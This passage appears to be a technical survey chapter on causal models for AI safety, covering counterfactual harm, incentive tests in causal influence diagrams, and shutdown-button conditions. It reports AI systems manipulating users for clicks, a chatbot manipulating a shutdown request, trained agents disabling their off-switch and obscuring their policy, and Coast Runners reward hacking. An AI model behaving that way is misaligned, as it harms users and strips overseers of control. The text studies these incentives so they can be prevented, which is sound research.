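Oberst and Sontag used the model to look for faults in a treatment policy, not to establish what would have happened to anyone. They simulated patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and trained a policy on 1,000 recorded treatments from which they had removed data on blood sugar and diabetes. Standard methods rated the new policy above the one that had produced the records, although the new policy was much worse. The counterfactual estimate was just as optimistic on average, but it identified the 10% of patients who had died and who, according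 to the model, would most likely have lived under the new policy. The record of one such patient showed that the policy would have stopped treatment while his blood sugar was dangerously low. Because the data did not include blood sugar, the model had learned that stopping treatment usually leads to discharge once the other vital signs are normal.

### Ranges over many causal models

A modeller can calculate the range of answers over many mechanisms instead of choosing one. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) do this for whole runs in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*. Each value of their random draw U lists the next state for every state and action, which makes U a mapping variable in Heckerman and Shachter's sense. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 10⁴⁰ such lists, too many to search, so Lally and colleagues derive formulas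 that give the limits of the range directly.

Without further assumptions, the chance that the outcome stays 2 in the example could be anything from 0 to 1. Assuming stability and a condition called counterfactual monotonicity narrows this range. Under counterfactual monotonicity, seeing an outcome cannot make it less probable under the other action, and failing to see a possible outcome cannot make it more probable. In the example, stability rules out outcome 1, and monotonicity limits outcome 3 to at most its ordinary probability of 0.5. Outcome 2 must then have a probability between 0.5 and 1. This range includes the Gumbel-max answer of 0.77 but not the single-number answer of 0. It covers only models that satisfy both assumptions, and recorded runs cannot confirm either assumption.

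The formulas also work when the transition probabilities are estimates. Lally and colleagues put a confidence interval around each one, and the counterfactual intervals then hold with at least the same confidence. They tested this on a grid in which an agent tries to reach a goal and avoid a fire. The average of all counterfactual answers must equal the ordinary expected reward of the new policy, which was 333.

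| Source of the transition probabilities | Average lower limit | Average upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simulated runs | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 simulated runs | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 simulated runs | 241 | 389 |
| known exactly | 249 | 387 |

All the intervals contain 333. More data reduces their width from 215 to 148, but a width of 138 remains even when the probabilities are known exactly, because the causal mechanism is still unknown. The test checks only the average, since no experiment can reveal the right answer for a single run.

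An algorithm can use these intervals to search for the smallest number of changed actions that would have achieved a given expected reward in every model considered. It works backwards from the last step. For each state and each number of changes still allowed, it chooses the action with the best worst-case result. In one recorded run that ended in the fire, changing one action avoided the fire in most of the alternative runs, but none reached the goal. With two changes, over 60% reached it.

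Lally and colleagues then compared their policies with ones based on the Gumbel-max model, using probabilities estimated from 100,000 runs. The figures are average rewards in the worst case, and they vary widely between runs.

| Task | Best possible | Policy based on intervals | Policy based on Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|---|
| grid, reliable moves | 283 | 283 | 227 |
| grid, unreliable moves | −21.1 | −21.9 | −56.6 |
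| frozen lake | 34.7 | 34.6 | −4.8 |
| aircraft | −11.1 | −24.6 | −78.3 |

The comparison favours the interval method, which optimizes this worst case. It shows how badly relying on the Gumbel-max model can turn out if another model is true, but not that the Gumbel-max model is false. The Gumbel-max policies also tended to underestimate how many actions had to change. Neither method accounts for a hidden factor that influenced both the recorded actions and their results, a problem that Lally and colleagues leave to future work.

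### Another token in a text

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler picks one at random. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) take a generated story about a Captain Lyra, who loses her crew's love in her pursuit of riches, and ask how the story would have gone if the model had called her Maeve.

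A new story generated with the new name would differ from the first by chance, even if the name made no difference, because the model doesn't save its earlier random draws. Chatzi and colleagues therefore use the Gumbel-max mechanism for every token and reuse the draws in the altered story. Their method works with any language model, adds almost no computation, and needs no further training or special prompts.

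For an AI system, the mechanism can be known rather than guessed. If the sampler really adds Gumbel draws and someone has kept them, the replay is exact. But the answer then depends on the sampler as well as the language model. Suppose the change of name shifts the probabilities of three possible next tokens as in the worked example, and the program originally picked the second token. Under Gumbel-max sampling, it would pick that token again with probability 0.77. If it instead sampled by looking up a single random number in a table of cumulative probabilities, it would certainly pick the third. Two companies could therefore run the same language model, with the same probabilities for every text, and still get different counterfactual answers.

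Chatzi and colleagues also use their method to look for bias. To find out whether a character's name changes how often she becomes a doctor, a tester only needs many stories with each name, because the average difference doesn't depend on how the draws are paired. Pairing usually makes the comparison less noisy and lets a reader see where two stories start to differ, but one altered story still isn't evidence of bias.

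### Harm compared with a default

Some proposals build counterfactuals into an AI system's objective. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, consider a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom then die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% recovery rate, but they write that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

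They define the harm of an action by comparing it with a default action, here no treatment. For each person, harm is how much less utility the action produced than the default would have, or zero if it produced no less. Benefit is how much more utility it produced, or zero if it produced no more. With a utility of 1 for survival and 0 for death, the expected values are as follows.

| | Recovery rate | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
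|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Benefit minus harm is always the difference in expected utility, so a system that maximizes expected utility is indifferent between the treatments. Richens and colleagues instead maximize

expected utility − λ × expected harm,

where λ expresses how averse the system is to causing harm. Any λ above zero favours treatment 1.

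The figure of 0.1 for treatment 2 depends on assuming that the treatment is equally likely to kill patients who would have lived without it and patients who would have died. Given only the recovery rates, the harm of either treatment could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Under the Gumbel-max model, the harm would be 0 for both, because in that model a treatment that raises the recovery rate never harms anyone.

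Another example separates aversion to harm from aversion to risk. Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return the $80. Suppose the assistant maximizes the expected return minus 0.004 times the variance. Leaving the investment alone then scores 60, the trade scores 70, and cancelling scores 80. Richens and colleagues show that no level of risk aversion makes such an assistant choose the trade, even though the trade can only help Alice. The trade does no harm relative to leaving her investment alone, but an assistant that counts harm this way chooses it only if λ is large. By my calculation from the same figures, the assistant still multiplies her investment by 20 if λ is below about 12.

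Richens and colleagues also prove a result about objectives that depend only on the context, the action and its outcome, such as ordinary reward functions and human ratings. They call an action strictly harmful if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Under mild conditions, for every such objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes would make it favour a strictly harmful action, even if the system were retrained. The theorem doesn't establish how likely such a change is. The remedy needs a causal model detailed enough to answer counterfactual questions, and outcome data cannot supply one.

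### A default action or a default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility instead of a default action. On their definition, an event harms someone if two conditions hold:

1. The person's utility is below the default.
2. The event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Beckers and colleagues use a notion of cause that allows some facts to stay fixed while the event changes. In their main example, a self-driving car finds a stationary car ahead and steers into a safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. Had it done nothing, the collision would have injured him more severely, so the swerve does not count as harm if it is simply compared with doing nothing. Beckers and colleagues instead hold fixed the fact that the cars did not collide. Bob would then have been unhurt without the swerve, so the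 swerve harmed him if the default is "uninjured". They add a category of strict harm, which excludes cases where the alternative would have been worse. The manufacturer can therefore say that the car did Bob no strict harm. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered clear. If he is right that he would have steered clear, adding the alert to the model as an option makes the harm strict.

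A default utility also helps distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit him. When a customer leaves no tip, the waiter is worse off than he would have been with one. Beckers and colleagues count this as harm in the United States, where waiters can expect tips, but not in European countries where they can't.

The definitions also disagree about the two treatments. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) counts treatment 1 as harming 16% of patients and treatment 2 as harming 20%, while the definition from Richens and colleagues gives 0% and 10%. The 20% are all the patients treatment 2 kills, including those the disease would have killed anyway. The 16% is the share of patients who die despite treatment 1 (20%) multiplied by the chance that treatment 2 would have cured them (80%).

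Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so avoiding harm would favour no treatment over treatment 2. Under the rule of Richens and colleagues, this happens only if λ is above 3, when 0.8 − 0.1λ falls below 0.5. A related objection is that the default action can never cause harm. For example, if the default is to follow clinical guidelines, and a patient treated according to them has a rare and terrible allergic reaction, this implies that the drug did not harm him. Richens and colleagues reply that the definition Beckers and colleagues propose counts some harmless actions as harmful and is too hard to compute for all but simple models. Beckers and colleagues accept that computing it is intractable in the worst case but expect most practical models to be small.

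The default matters even more if it changes over time. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) describes three hypothetical options for tuberculosis, with outcomes ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (cure without side effects).

| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | rank 1 for 1/6 of patients, rank 4 for 5/6 |
| Strong antibiotics | rank 2 for 1/2, rank 5 for 1/2 |
| Weak antibiotics | rank 3 for 5/6, rank 6 for 1/6 |

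Suppose a hospital adopts a new treatment whenever at least as many patients would do better on it as would do worse. It switches from no treatment to strong antibiotics, because at least half of the patients do better. It then switches to weak antibiotics for the same reason. But at least two thirds of patients do worse on weak antibiotics than with no treatment, so the hospital switches back to no treatment. Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing expected utilities instead, which cannot produce a cycle. If each outcome's utility equals its rank, all three options have an expected utility of 3.5.

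The cycle depends on counting patients without regard to how much each gains or loses, and on replacing the default after every switch. The rule of Richens and colleagues gives each action a single score against one fixed default, so it cannot cycle. But someone has to choose that default. Measuring harm against leaving Alice's investment alone treats the risk she took as her own responsibility. If the default were instead to cancel the investment and return her $80, an assistant that did nothing would count as harming her whenever the return fell below $80, which happens about 42% of the time.

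## What can a causal diagram predict about an AI system's incentives?

Developers want to know what an AI system is likely to do before it acts, and an influence diagram can help them predict this. Decision analysts draw these diagrams to help a client choose. Everitt and colleagues instead draw the decision that a machine-learning system faces, assume training will find a policy that maximizes the system's objective, and work out how any such policy must behave.

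The method works without knowledge of the system's inner workings. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) assumes only that the system is capable enough to do what serves its objective. A chess program, for example, often has an incentive to capture its opponent's queen, whatever algorithm it uses. An incentive in this sense is a property of optimal policies, so a system can have one whether or not it has desires.

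The value of information and the value of control are poor predictors of a system's behaviour because they can be positive even for variables the system cannot observe or affect. A chess program would gain if it could make its opponent resign at once, but no move does that. A pilot would gain from knowing the altitude even if the altimeter is broken.

### Completing the model with a policy

A structural causal influence model has four parts:

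1. a causal influence diagram, in which all arrows among the non-decision variables stand for causal influence
2. a random term for each variable, independent of the others
3. a probability distribution for the random terms
4. a function for each variable except the decisions, which fixes its value from its parents and its random term.

A decision has no function until an agent supplies a policy. The policy can depend on the agent's observations and on the decision's own random term, which lets the agent choose at random. Once we add the policy, every variable has a function, and we have an ordinary structural causal model in which interventions and counterfactuals work as usual. Dawid described an informal version of this hybrid of influence diagrams and structural causal models in 2002.

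### Counterfactuals upstream of the decision

Everitt and colleagues did not use canonical form, even though it also combines decisions with deterministic functions. The university's grade predictor shows why. Its inputs are the applicant's high school and gender, race affects the grade only through school and education, and the utility is the accuracy of the prediction.

Putthe diagram in canonical form is not enough to determine whether the prediction would have been different if the applicant's race had been different. The only decision is the prediction, and only accuracy responds to it, so canonical form requires a deterministic function for accuracy alone. Race, school, education and grade can remain ordinary chance nodes. Heckerman and Shachter's procedure copies only what responds to the decisions, so it leaves a single race node and no way to give it a second value. A modeller could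 even reverse the arrow from race to school without changing any probability or violating canonical form, and the diagram would then contain no path from race to the prediction.

We can repair this by adding an imaginary decision, an atomic intervention on race. Suppose the university has chosen its policy, so the prediction is a fixed function of school and gender. School now responds to a decision, so it must become a deterministic function of race and a mapping variable, school(race), which specifies the school the applicant would attend under each race. To answer the question, we copy race, school and prediction, keep school(race) the same for the originals and the copies, and intervene to set the copied race to a different value. If the copied school differs from the actual one, the prediction may differ too.

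The modeller needs another imaginary intervention, this time on school, to write education as a function of school, and one on education to write the grade as a function of education. Everitt and colleagues note that a diagram becomes fully causal if every node is given a decision as a parent. A structural causal influence model assumes from the start that all these interventions make sense.

As with gender and breast cancer, the answer depends on which intervention we imagine. If the applicant had been of a different race from birth, they might have gone to a different school, but changing only the race entered on the application form would have changed neither the school nor the prediction. A modeller who draws an arrow from race to school is committed to imagining a different race from birth.

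Canonical form can also hide a path downstream of a decision. In the doctor's problem, the recommendation and the treatment both qualify as causes of the cure, so the doctor may draw an arrow straight from the recommendation to the cure and none from the treatment. Everitt and colleagues give a similar abstract example. To predict whether a system will try to control the intermediate variable, we need the missing arrow from that variable to the outcome.

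### When the best policy has to respond

A policy responds to a variable X if, for some setting of the random terms, intervening on X would change the decision. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. Heckerman and Shachter use "responsive" for the opposite direction, in which the decision changes the variable.

The graphical test for a response incentive uses the minimal reduction, the graph without the arrows from nonrequisite observations to the decision. A graph admits a response incentive on X exactly when its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to the decision. A missing path rules out the incentive because nonrequisite observations have no value, so some optimal policy ignores them all. Under that policy, a change in X can reach the decision only along arrows that remain in the reduction. If those arrows form no path from X to the decision, the decision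 stays the same, so not every optimal policy responds to X.

In the grade predictor, the reduction removes the nonrequisite arrow from gender but keeps the path race → school → prediction, so the graph admits a response incentive on race but not on gender.

In a made-up example, half the applicants belong to group A and half to group B. Strong schools take 80% of group A and 20% of group B. Later, 80% of the students from strong schools get high grades, compared with 30% of the others.

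| Input besides gender | Best rule | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| school | "high" for strong schools, "low" for others | 75% |
| race | "high" for group A, "low" for group B | 65% |
| none | "high" for everyone | 55% |

With the school as an input, the best rule predicts low grades for 80 in 100 applicants from group B. If no applicant would attend a worse school in group A than in group B, 60 of these 80 would have attended a strong school had they belonged to group A, and the rule would have predicted high grades for them. Without that assumption, the number could be anywhere from 60 to 80. The university's records show that the prediction responds to race, but they are not enough to determine the exact number.

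### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a policy is counterfactually fair with respect to an attribute A if, for every possible set of observations and every pair of values a and a′,

P(D would be d if A were a′ | observations, a) = P(D = d | observations, a).

For an applicant from group B at a weaker school, the probability of a "high" prediction is 0 on the right-hand side and at least 0.75 on the left, so the predictor is counterfactually unfair.

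Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute exactly when that attribute has a response incentive. Kusner and colleagues had shown only that a decision can be counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute only if the attribute is an ancestor of the decision. Gender meets this weaker condition because it is an input, so a badly trained predictor could still treat men and women differently, but a predictor can be optimal without doing so.

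To remove the incentive, Everitt and colleagues suggest withholding the applicant's school from the model. In the numerical example, this lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points, and everyone gets the same prediction. It also makes race useful for prediction, so if race or something closely correlated with it later enters the inputs, the best rule will sort applicants by race.

The definition may classify too many decisions as unfair, because it counts every causal path from the attribute to the decision. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) describes the dispute over admissions at Berkeley, which rejected women more often because they tended to apply to departments with lower admission rates. Silvia Chiappa argued in 2019 that this was not unfair on the college's part, and proposed counting only the effects along unfair paths.

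The graph doesn't show which paths are unfair. In another example from the 2020 paper, a model predicts car accidents from a driver's address and marital status. Race affects where people live, and the address affects the number of recorded accidents but not the number that happen. An accurate predictor of recorded accidents may respond to race, although race has no effect on driving. Carey and colleagues considered calling unfairness incentivized only if observing the attribute would also improve the predictions. Observing race would not improve them once the model has the address, so under this test the unfairness would not count as incentivized. That seems too lenient here, although the same result might be right for the Berkeley example.

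Carey describes a different test by Ashurst and colleagues, who say that a system introduces unfairness if the gap between groups is larger in its predictions than in the actual outcomes. The grade predictor introduces unfairness in this sense when the school is an input. It predicts high grades for 80% of group A and 20% of group B, while 70% of group A and 40% of group B actually get them.

### Using one variable to gain utility

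A response incentive concerns what affects the decision, but to predict manipulation we need to know what the decision will affect, and why. In Everitt and colleagues' other main example, a system chooses posts for a user and gets a reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both the posts and the opinions affect the clicks.

Suppose the system can show political or apolitical posts. Political posts leave the user agitated with probability 0.8, and apolitical ones with probability 0.2 (these numbers are also invented). Her chance of clicking depends on the type of post and her mood.

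| Posts | If she is agitated | If she is calm |
|---|---|---|
| political | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| apolitical | 0.7 | 0.4 |

In either mood, she is more likely to click on an apolitical post. But the overall click rate is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54 for political posts and only 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.46 for apolitical ones. The best policy shows her political posts because they tend to agitate her, and she clicks more when she is agitated.

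A nested counterfactual isolates this effect. Write X_d for the value that X would take if the decision were d. Then U_{X_d} is the utility if X took that value while the decision itself stayed as the policy chose it. In the example, the user sees political posts but is in the mood that apolitical posts would have produced. Her click rate would be

0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.36.

An ordinary trial of the two feeds does not produce this combination. The calculation relies on the cross-world assumption that the model's random terms are independent.

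X has an instrumental control incentive if, for every optimal policy, there is some possible set of observations and some alternative decision d for which

E(U_{X_d} | observations) ≠ E(U | observations).

Here 0.36 differs from 0.54, so the user's mood has such an incentive. The name comes from the idea that the system controls X as a means of gaining utility.

The graphical test is simpler than the one for response incentives. A graph admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. If no path leads from the decision to X, a different decision would not change X. If no path leads from X to the utility, changing X would not change the utility. In both cases, the nested counterfactual equals the actual utility. In the recommender, the clicks and the influenced opinions meet the condition, but the user's earlier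 opinions do not, although they have a value of control.

Both tests are sound, so if the required path is missing, no model with that graph has the incentive. They are also complete, but this means only that if the path exists, at least one model with that graph has the incentive. For instrumental control, the proof constructs a model in which the decision is 0 or 1, each later variable on the path copies the one before it, and the last variable is the utility. The best decision is 1, but if X had instead responded to a decision of 0, the utility would have been 0. Other models with the same graph may have no incentive, for instance because the user's clicks happen not to depend on her mood.

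### Changing the recommender's reward

Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. The predictions come from a separate model of the user's original opinions, so no path leads from the posts through her influenced opinions to the reward. In the numerical example, the system would now choose apolitical posts, because these get more clicks whatever her initial mood. It still has an instrumental control incentive on predicted clicks, so it looks for posts she would like.

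The change works only if the predictions leave out the effects of the posts. If the developers trained the click model on records of users who had already been reading one kind of feed, it would learn rates of 0.54 and 0.46, and the system would go back to agitating people. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model on posts offered individually.

Carey considers a variant that rewards the clicks a user would make if she had seen only posts that change nobody's opinions. Nobody can observe those clicks, since her real clicks depend on her real opinions. He cites Carroll and colleagues (2022), who make some further assumptions to infer such clicks from gradual shifts in long records of behaviour.

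The redesign can also fail because of a proxy. In 2020 Carey and colleagues warned that removing an incentive on one variable means little if another variable is a proxy for it. For example, a reward that rises with users' anger might favour much the same posts as one that rises with extreme opinions.

### Side effects and intentions

Under the new reward, the posts still change the user's opinions, but the system no longer gains from the change. Carey adds the concept of an impact incentive for such cases. A variable has an impact incentive if every optimal policy moves it more than a given distance from where some baseline policy would have left it. A graph admits an impact incentive if the variable and some utility node are both descendants of the decision, even if no directed path connects the two.

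One proposed remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty for moving the variable away from its baseline. This creates a path from the variable to the utility, which gives the system an instrumental control incentive it didn't have before. The system will then try to keep users' opinions from changing, even when the influences on them have nothing to do with the system. Carey thinks this could be desirable if political content creators were driving users towards extremism. If the concern is only that the system might manipulate people, he prefers to remove the path, which leaves users free to develop new interests.

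Developers can estimate the distribution of opinions under each policy by experiment, so they could base the penalty on that distribution instead of on what each user's opinions would otherwise have been, which no experiment can show.

Intent requires more than an instrumental control incentive. On a definition that Carey takes from earlier work, a system intends to influence a variable if some worse policy would do at least as well as the chosen one if it had the same effect on that variable. If apolitical posts agitated users as much as political ones do, their click rate would be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64, above the 0.54 of the actual policy, so the recommender intends to agitate users in this sense. If political posts were instead far more popular, with click rates of 0.9 among agitated users and 0.6 among others, against 0.4 and 0.1 for apolitical posts, agitation would still raise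 the click rate and the instrumental control incentive would remain. But even with the same effect on mood, apolitical posts would reach only 0.34, compared with 0.84 for political posts, so the recommender would not be choosing political posts in order to agitate users.

### A shutdown button

For a shutdown button, a response incentive is desirable, because a system should react when someone tells it to stop. An instrumental control incentive on the instruction is a danger sign, because the system may gain by preventing or changing it. In a chapter of his thesis written with Tom Everitt, Carey models the problem as a chain:

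first decision → human's request → second decision → shutdown → human's utility.

His example is a chatbot whose user is equally likely to value the conversation or not. If the chatbot continues, her utility is 1 if she values it and −1 if she does not. If it shuts down, her utility is 0. The chatbot first decides whether to manipulate her, which would make her ask for the opposite of what is good for her. It then decides whether to obey her request.

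The user gets an expected utility of 1/2 from a chatbot that obeys her without manipulating her, and the same from one that manipulates her and then does the opposite of what she asks. Both respond to her request, so a response incentive does not guarantee obedience. But if she came to care only about being obeyed, the manipulative chatbot, unlike the obedient one, would serve her worse than one that shut down.

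Carey and Everitt therefore set three conditions:

- Obedience: the system shuts down whenever the human requests it.
- Vigilance: the human requests a shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she expects continuing to be worse for her than stopping.
- Caution: shutting down would leave her with an expected utility of at least zero, so the system has not made itself indispensable.

Together these guarantee that the system does not harm her in expectation. She asks it to stop whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and it does, so the policy is at least as good for her as always shutting down. Caution ensures that always shutting down has an expected value of at least zero for her.

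These definitions allow a direct comparison of several safety proposals.

| Proposal | Method | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | adds a reward that compensates for the loss from shutting down | may build other agents that keep running after a shutdown |
| Causal indifference | prepares for either request as if its actions could not affect which one comes | may leave the human without the information she needs |
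| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | learns the human's preferences from her behaviour and serves them | may ignore her if its initial beliefs are wrong or she acts irrationally |
| Constrained optimization | pursues its task subject to the three conditions | needs to know her utility to check vigilance and caution |

The two indifference methods remove the instrumental control incentive on the request, but that alone is not enough for safety. Carey and Everitt's own proposal, constrained optimization, meets all three conditions by construction whenever some policy can. They acknowledge that a system with full knowledge of the human's utility would have little need for her instructions. In practice, the method would have to rely on approximations, such as favouring actions with small or reversible effects.

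### How far to trust the prediction

All these results depend on the graph being correct. Developers know part of it because they choose the system's inputs and its reward. But the arrows between race and school, or between posts and opinions, are claims about people and need separate evidence. Carey also notes that some situations do not fit a fixed graph, and that measuring unfairness directly may be better when experimental data is plentiful.

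The diagram does not show how strong an incentive is. A recommender that gains 18 clicks in 100 from agitating its users has the same diagram as one that gains one click in a million.

If a variable has no response incentive, at least one optimal policy ignores it, but others may still use it. Suppose half of the men and half of the women got high grades, and the grade predictor had gender as its only input. Predicting "high" for men and "low" for women would be as accurate as any other rule. Training could produce this rule even though the objective doesn't favour it.

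When a diagram has several decisions, the incentive at one can depend on the policy at another. In Carey's example, a combination lock opens only if both digits are 9. If the first decision is 9, the second digit has an instrumental control incentive. If the first is 8, no choice of second digit can open the lock, so the incentive disappears. One can still apply the single-decision test by treating the other decisions as chance nodes. If the test rules out an incentive at the remaining decision, no policy at the others can create it.

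The answer also depends on what the modeller treats as the agent. In an example that Carey credits to Paul Christiano, a program estimates the expected reward of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. If we treat the whole program as an agent that maximizes reward, it has an instrumental control incentive on the next state of its environment. If we treat only the part that compares the estimates as the agent, its utility is the estimate, and the next state is a side effect. The program behaves the same way under both descriptions, so changing which part we call the agent doesn't make it safer.

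Finally, trained systems may not be optimal. The model predicts that a recommender will show political posts, which get 0.54 clicks, but one whose training stopped early might show apolitical posts, which get 0.46. Some trained systems do behave as the theory suggests. Carey cites an agent in the boat-racing game Coast Runners that learned to collect power-ups repeatedly instead of finishing the course, because this raised its score. He also cites 2020 work by Krueger and colleagues in which learning systems sometimes changed the distribution of the data they would later face. His thesis contains no experiments on AI systems, so it does not measure how often the graphical tests predict correctly.

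## What changes when the agent can adapt to an intervention?

The incentive tests assume that the agent has found the best policy for its environment. If someone then changes the environment, the agent may keep its old policy or switch to a new one, depending on whether it learns of the change in time. An ordinary influence diagram does not distinguish these two cases, although they can have very different results.

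### Before or after the agent chooses a policy

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a mouse that can go left or right to look for cheese. In a simplified version, the diagram has two nodes, with an arrow from the mouse's decision to its utility, which is 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse's best policy is to go right, which succeeds 90% of the time.

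Suppose someone lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1. A mouse that has already settled on going right will find the cheese only 10% of the time. A mouse that learns of the change before choosing its policy will go left and find it 90% of the time, as often as before the change.

Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, call an intervention pre-policy if the agents can take it into account when they choose their policies, and post-policy if they can't. For a system that learns by trial and error, a pre-policy intervention lasts throughout training, while a post-policy intervention happens in a single run after training.

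Only a change hidden from the mouse fits Heckerman and Shachter's definition of an atomic intervention. If someone announces that the cheese is on the left, the mouse goes left. Without the announcement, it would go right, even if the cheese happened to be on the left. An announced change therefore affects the mouse's choice directly, not only through the cheese's location.

### A node for each mechanism

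Hammond, Kenton and their colleagues remove the ambiguity by adding a node for each variable's mechanism. For a chance or utility node, the mechanism is the table or function that determines its value from its parents, and for a decision, it is the agent's policy. Each mechanism node has an arrow to its own variable and can also have arrows to policies. In the mouse's diagram, an arrow runs from the mechanism for finding cheese to the mouse's policy.

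A pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism node, so it can affect the policy through these arrows, whereas a post-policy intervention changes only the ordinary variable and leaves the policy unchanged.

Mechanism nodes resemble Dawid's regime nodes, which indicate how a variable gets its value. In 2002, Dawid also described a graph with a parameter node for each variable. He acknowledged that these nodes might be linked but did not study the links. Causal models usually assume that no such links exist. For example, the way altitude affects temperature does not change when we move to a country with higher mountains. A policy breaks this assumption because the agent chooses it based on how everything else works.

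How far a trained system adapts also depends on its learning algorithm. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, reports tests in small grid worlds where a user can interrupt the system or override its actions. Black-box optimization, which includes evolutionary methods, takes every effect of the interruptions into account, and the resulting systems try to disable their off-switch and obscure their policy. Systems trained with Q-learning do neither, because Q-learning estimates the value of each action as if the system will always be free to take the best action next. To predict how a system will respond to an off-switch, a developer therefore needs to know its learning algorithm as well as its reward.

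### Several agents

Hammond and colleagues extend structural causal influence models to several agents, each with its own decisions and utilities, and call these models structural causal games. They describe Heckerman and Shachter's work as a precursor. Each decision in a game has a rationality relation, which lists the policies the agent might choose given the other mechanisms. Usually these are the policies that maximize the agent's expected utility, but the relation can also describe an agent that settles for a policy that is nearly as good.

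With two agents, each one's best policy may depend on the other's, so the arrows between mechanisms can form a cycle, even though arrows between ordinary variables cannot. The model's solutions are the combinations of policies that satisfy all the rationality relations at once. If every agent has one decision and plays a best response to the others, these solutions are the Nash equilibria, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. A game may have several equilibria, so a causal query may have several answers, but one can still check whether a claim is true in every equilibrium.

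In one example, a worker decides whether to go to university, and a firm decides whether to hire him. He knows whether he is hard-working or lazy, but the firm sees only whether he went to university. He gains 5 from getting a job, and he loses 1 from going to university if he is hard-working and 2 if he is lazy. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one and loses 1 from rejecting a hard worker.

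Suppose half of all workers are hard-working. If a worker's education gives the firm no information about whether they are hard-working, the firm's average payoff is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 from hiring and −0.5 from rejecting, so it should hire. Three of the game's equilibria give the worker the following average payoffs.

| Equilibrium | Free choice | Forced to attend, post-policy | Forced to attend, pre-policy |
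|---|---|---|---|
| Firm hires only graduates, everyone attends | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Firm hires everyone, nobody attends | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Firm hires only non-graduates, nobody attends | 5 | −1.5 | 3.5 |

In the third equilibrium, the firm loses nothing by rejecting graduates because there aren't any. A worker who is forced to attend after the firm has fixed its policy pays for university and gets no job. If the firm knows in advance that everyone must attend, it hires graduates, whichever equilibrium it would otherwise have been in. So only the pre-policy question has a single answer here.

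Counterfactuals have the same ambiguity. We can ask how a worker who did not attend would have fared if he had attended on that one occasion, or if he had always had a policy of attending and the firm had known it.

The set of answers also depends on which equilibria the modeller allows. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* describes a store that sets a price and a customer who threatens to buy only at a discount. If the store believes him, it may lower the price. But a customer who really wants the product would do better to buy even at full price, so the threat is not credible. Subgame perfection, a stricter condition, rules out this threat by requiring an equilibrium in every part of the game that can be solved separately.

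An intervention can also be known to only some agents, as when a university offers workers a subsidy without telling the firm. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the framework to such cases by letting each agent choose its policy based only on the interventions it can see.

### Finding the agents by experiment

So far, the modeller has had to say which nodes are decisions. Kenton and colleagues propose identifying them by experiment. Roughly, they define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its prices to maximize profit is an agent, because it would set different prices if its customers reacted differently, but a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

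In their full mouse example, the floor is icy. The mouse moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way, so its position is now a node between its decision and its utility. The mouse finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right, and 0.3 if it chooses left.

The procedure for finding the agent has three steps:

1. For each pair of nodes, including mechanisms, hold all the others fixed and vary one of the pair. If the other one's distribution changes, draw an arrow to it.
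2. Mark an arrow from one mechanism to another as terminal if it passes two tests. It must remain when the first mechanism's variable no longer affects its children, and it must disappear when the second mechanism's variable no longer affects its own children.
3. Classify a variable as a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism, and as a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

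If an experimenter makes the floor so icy that the mouse slips three times out of four, the mouse learns to choose left to end up on the right. The graph therefore has an arrow from the mechanism of the mouse's position to its policy. But if the mouse's chance of getting cheese no longer depended on its position, it would have no reason to adapt to the ice. The arrow is therefore not terminal, because the position matters to the mouse only as a way to get cheese.

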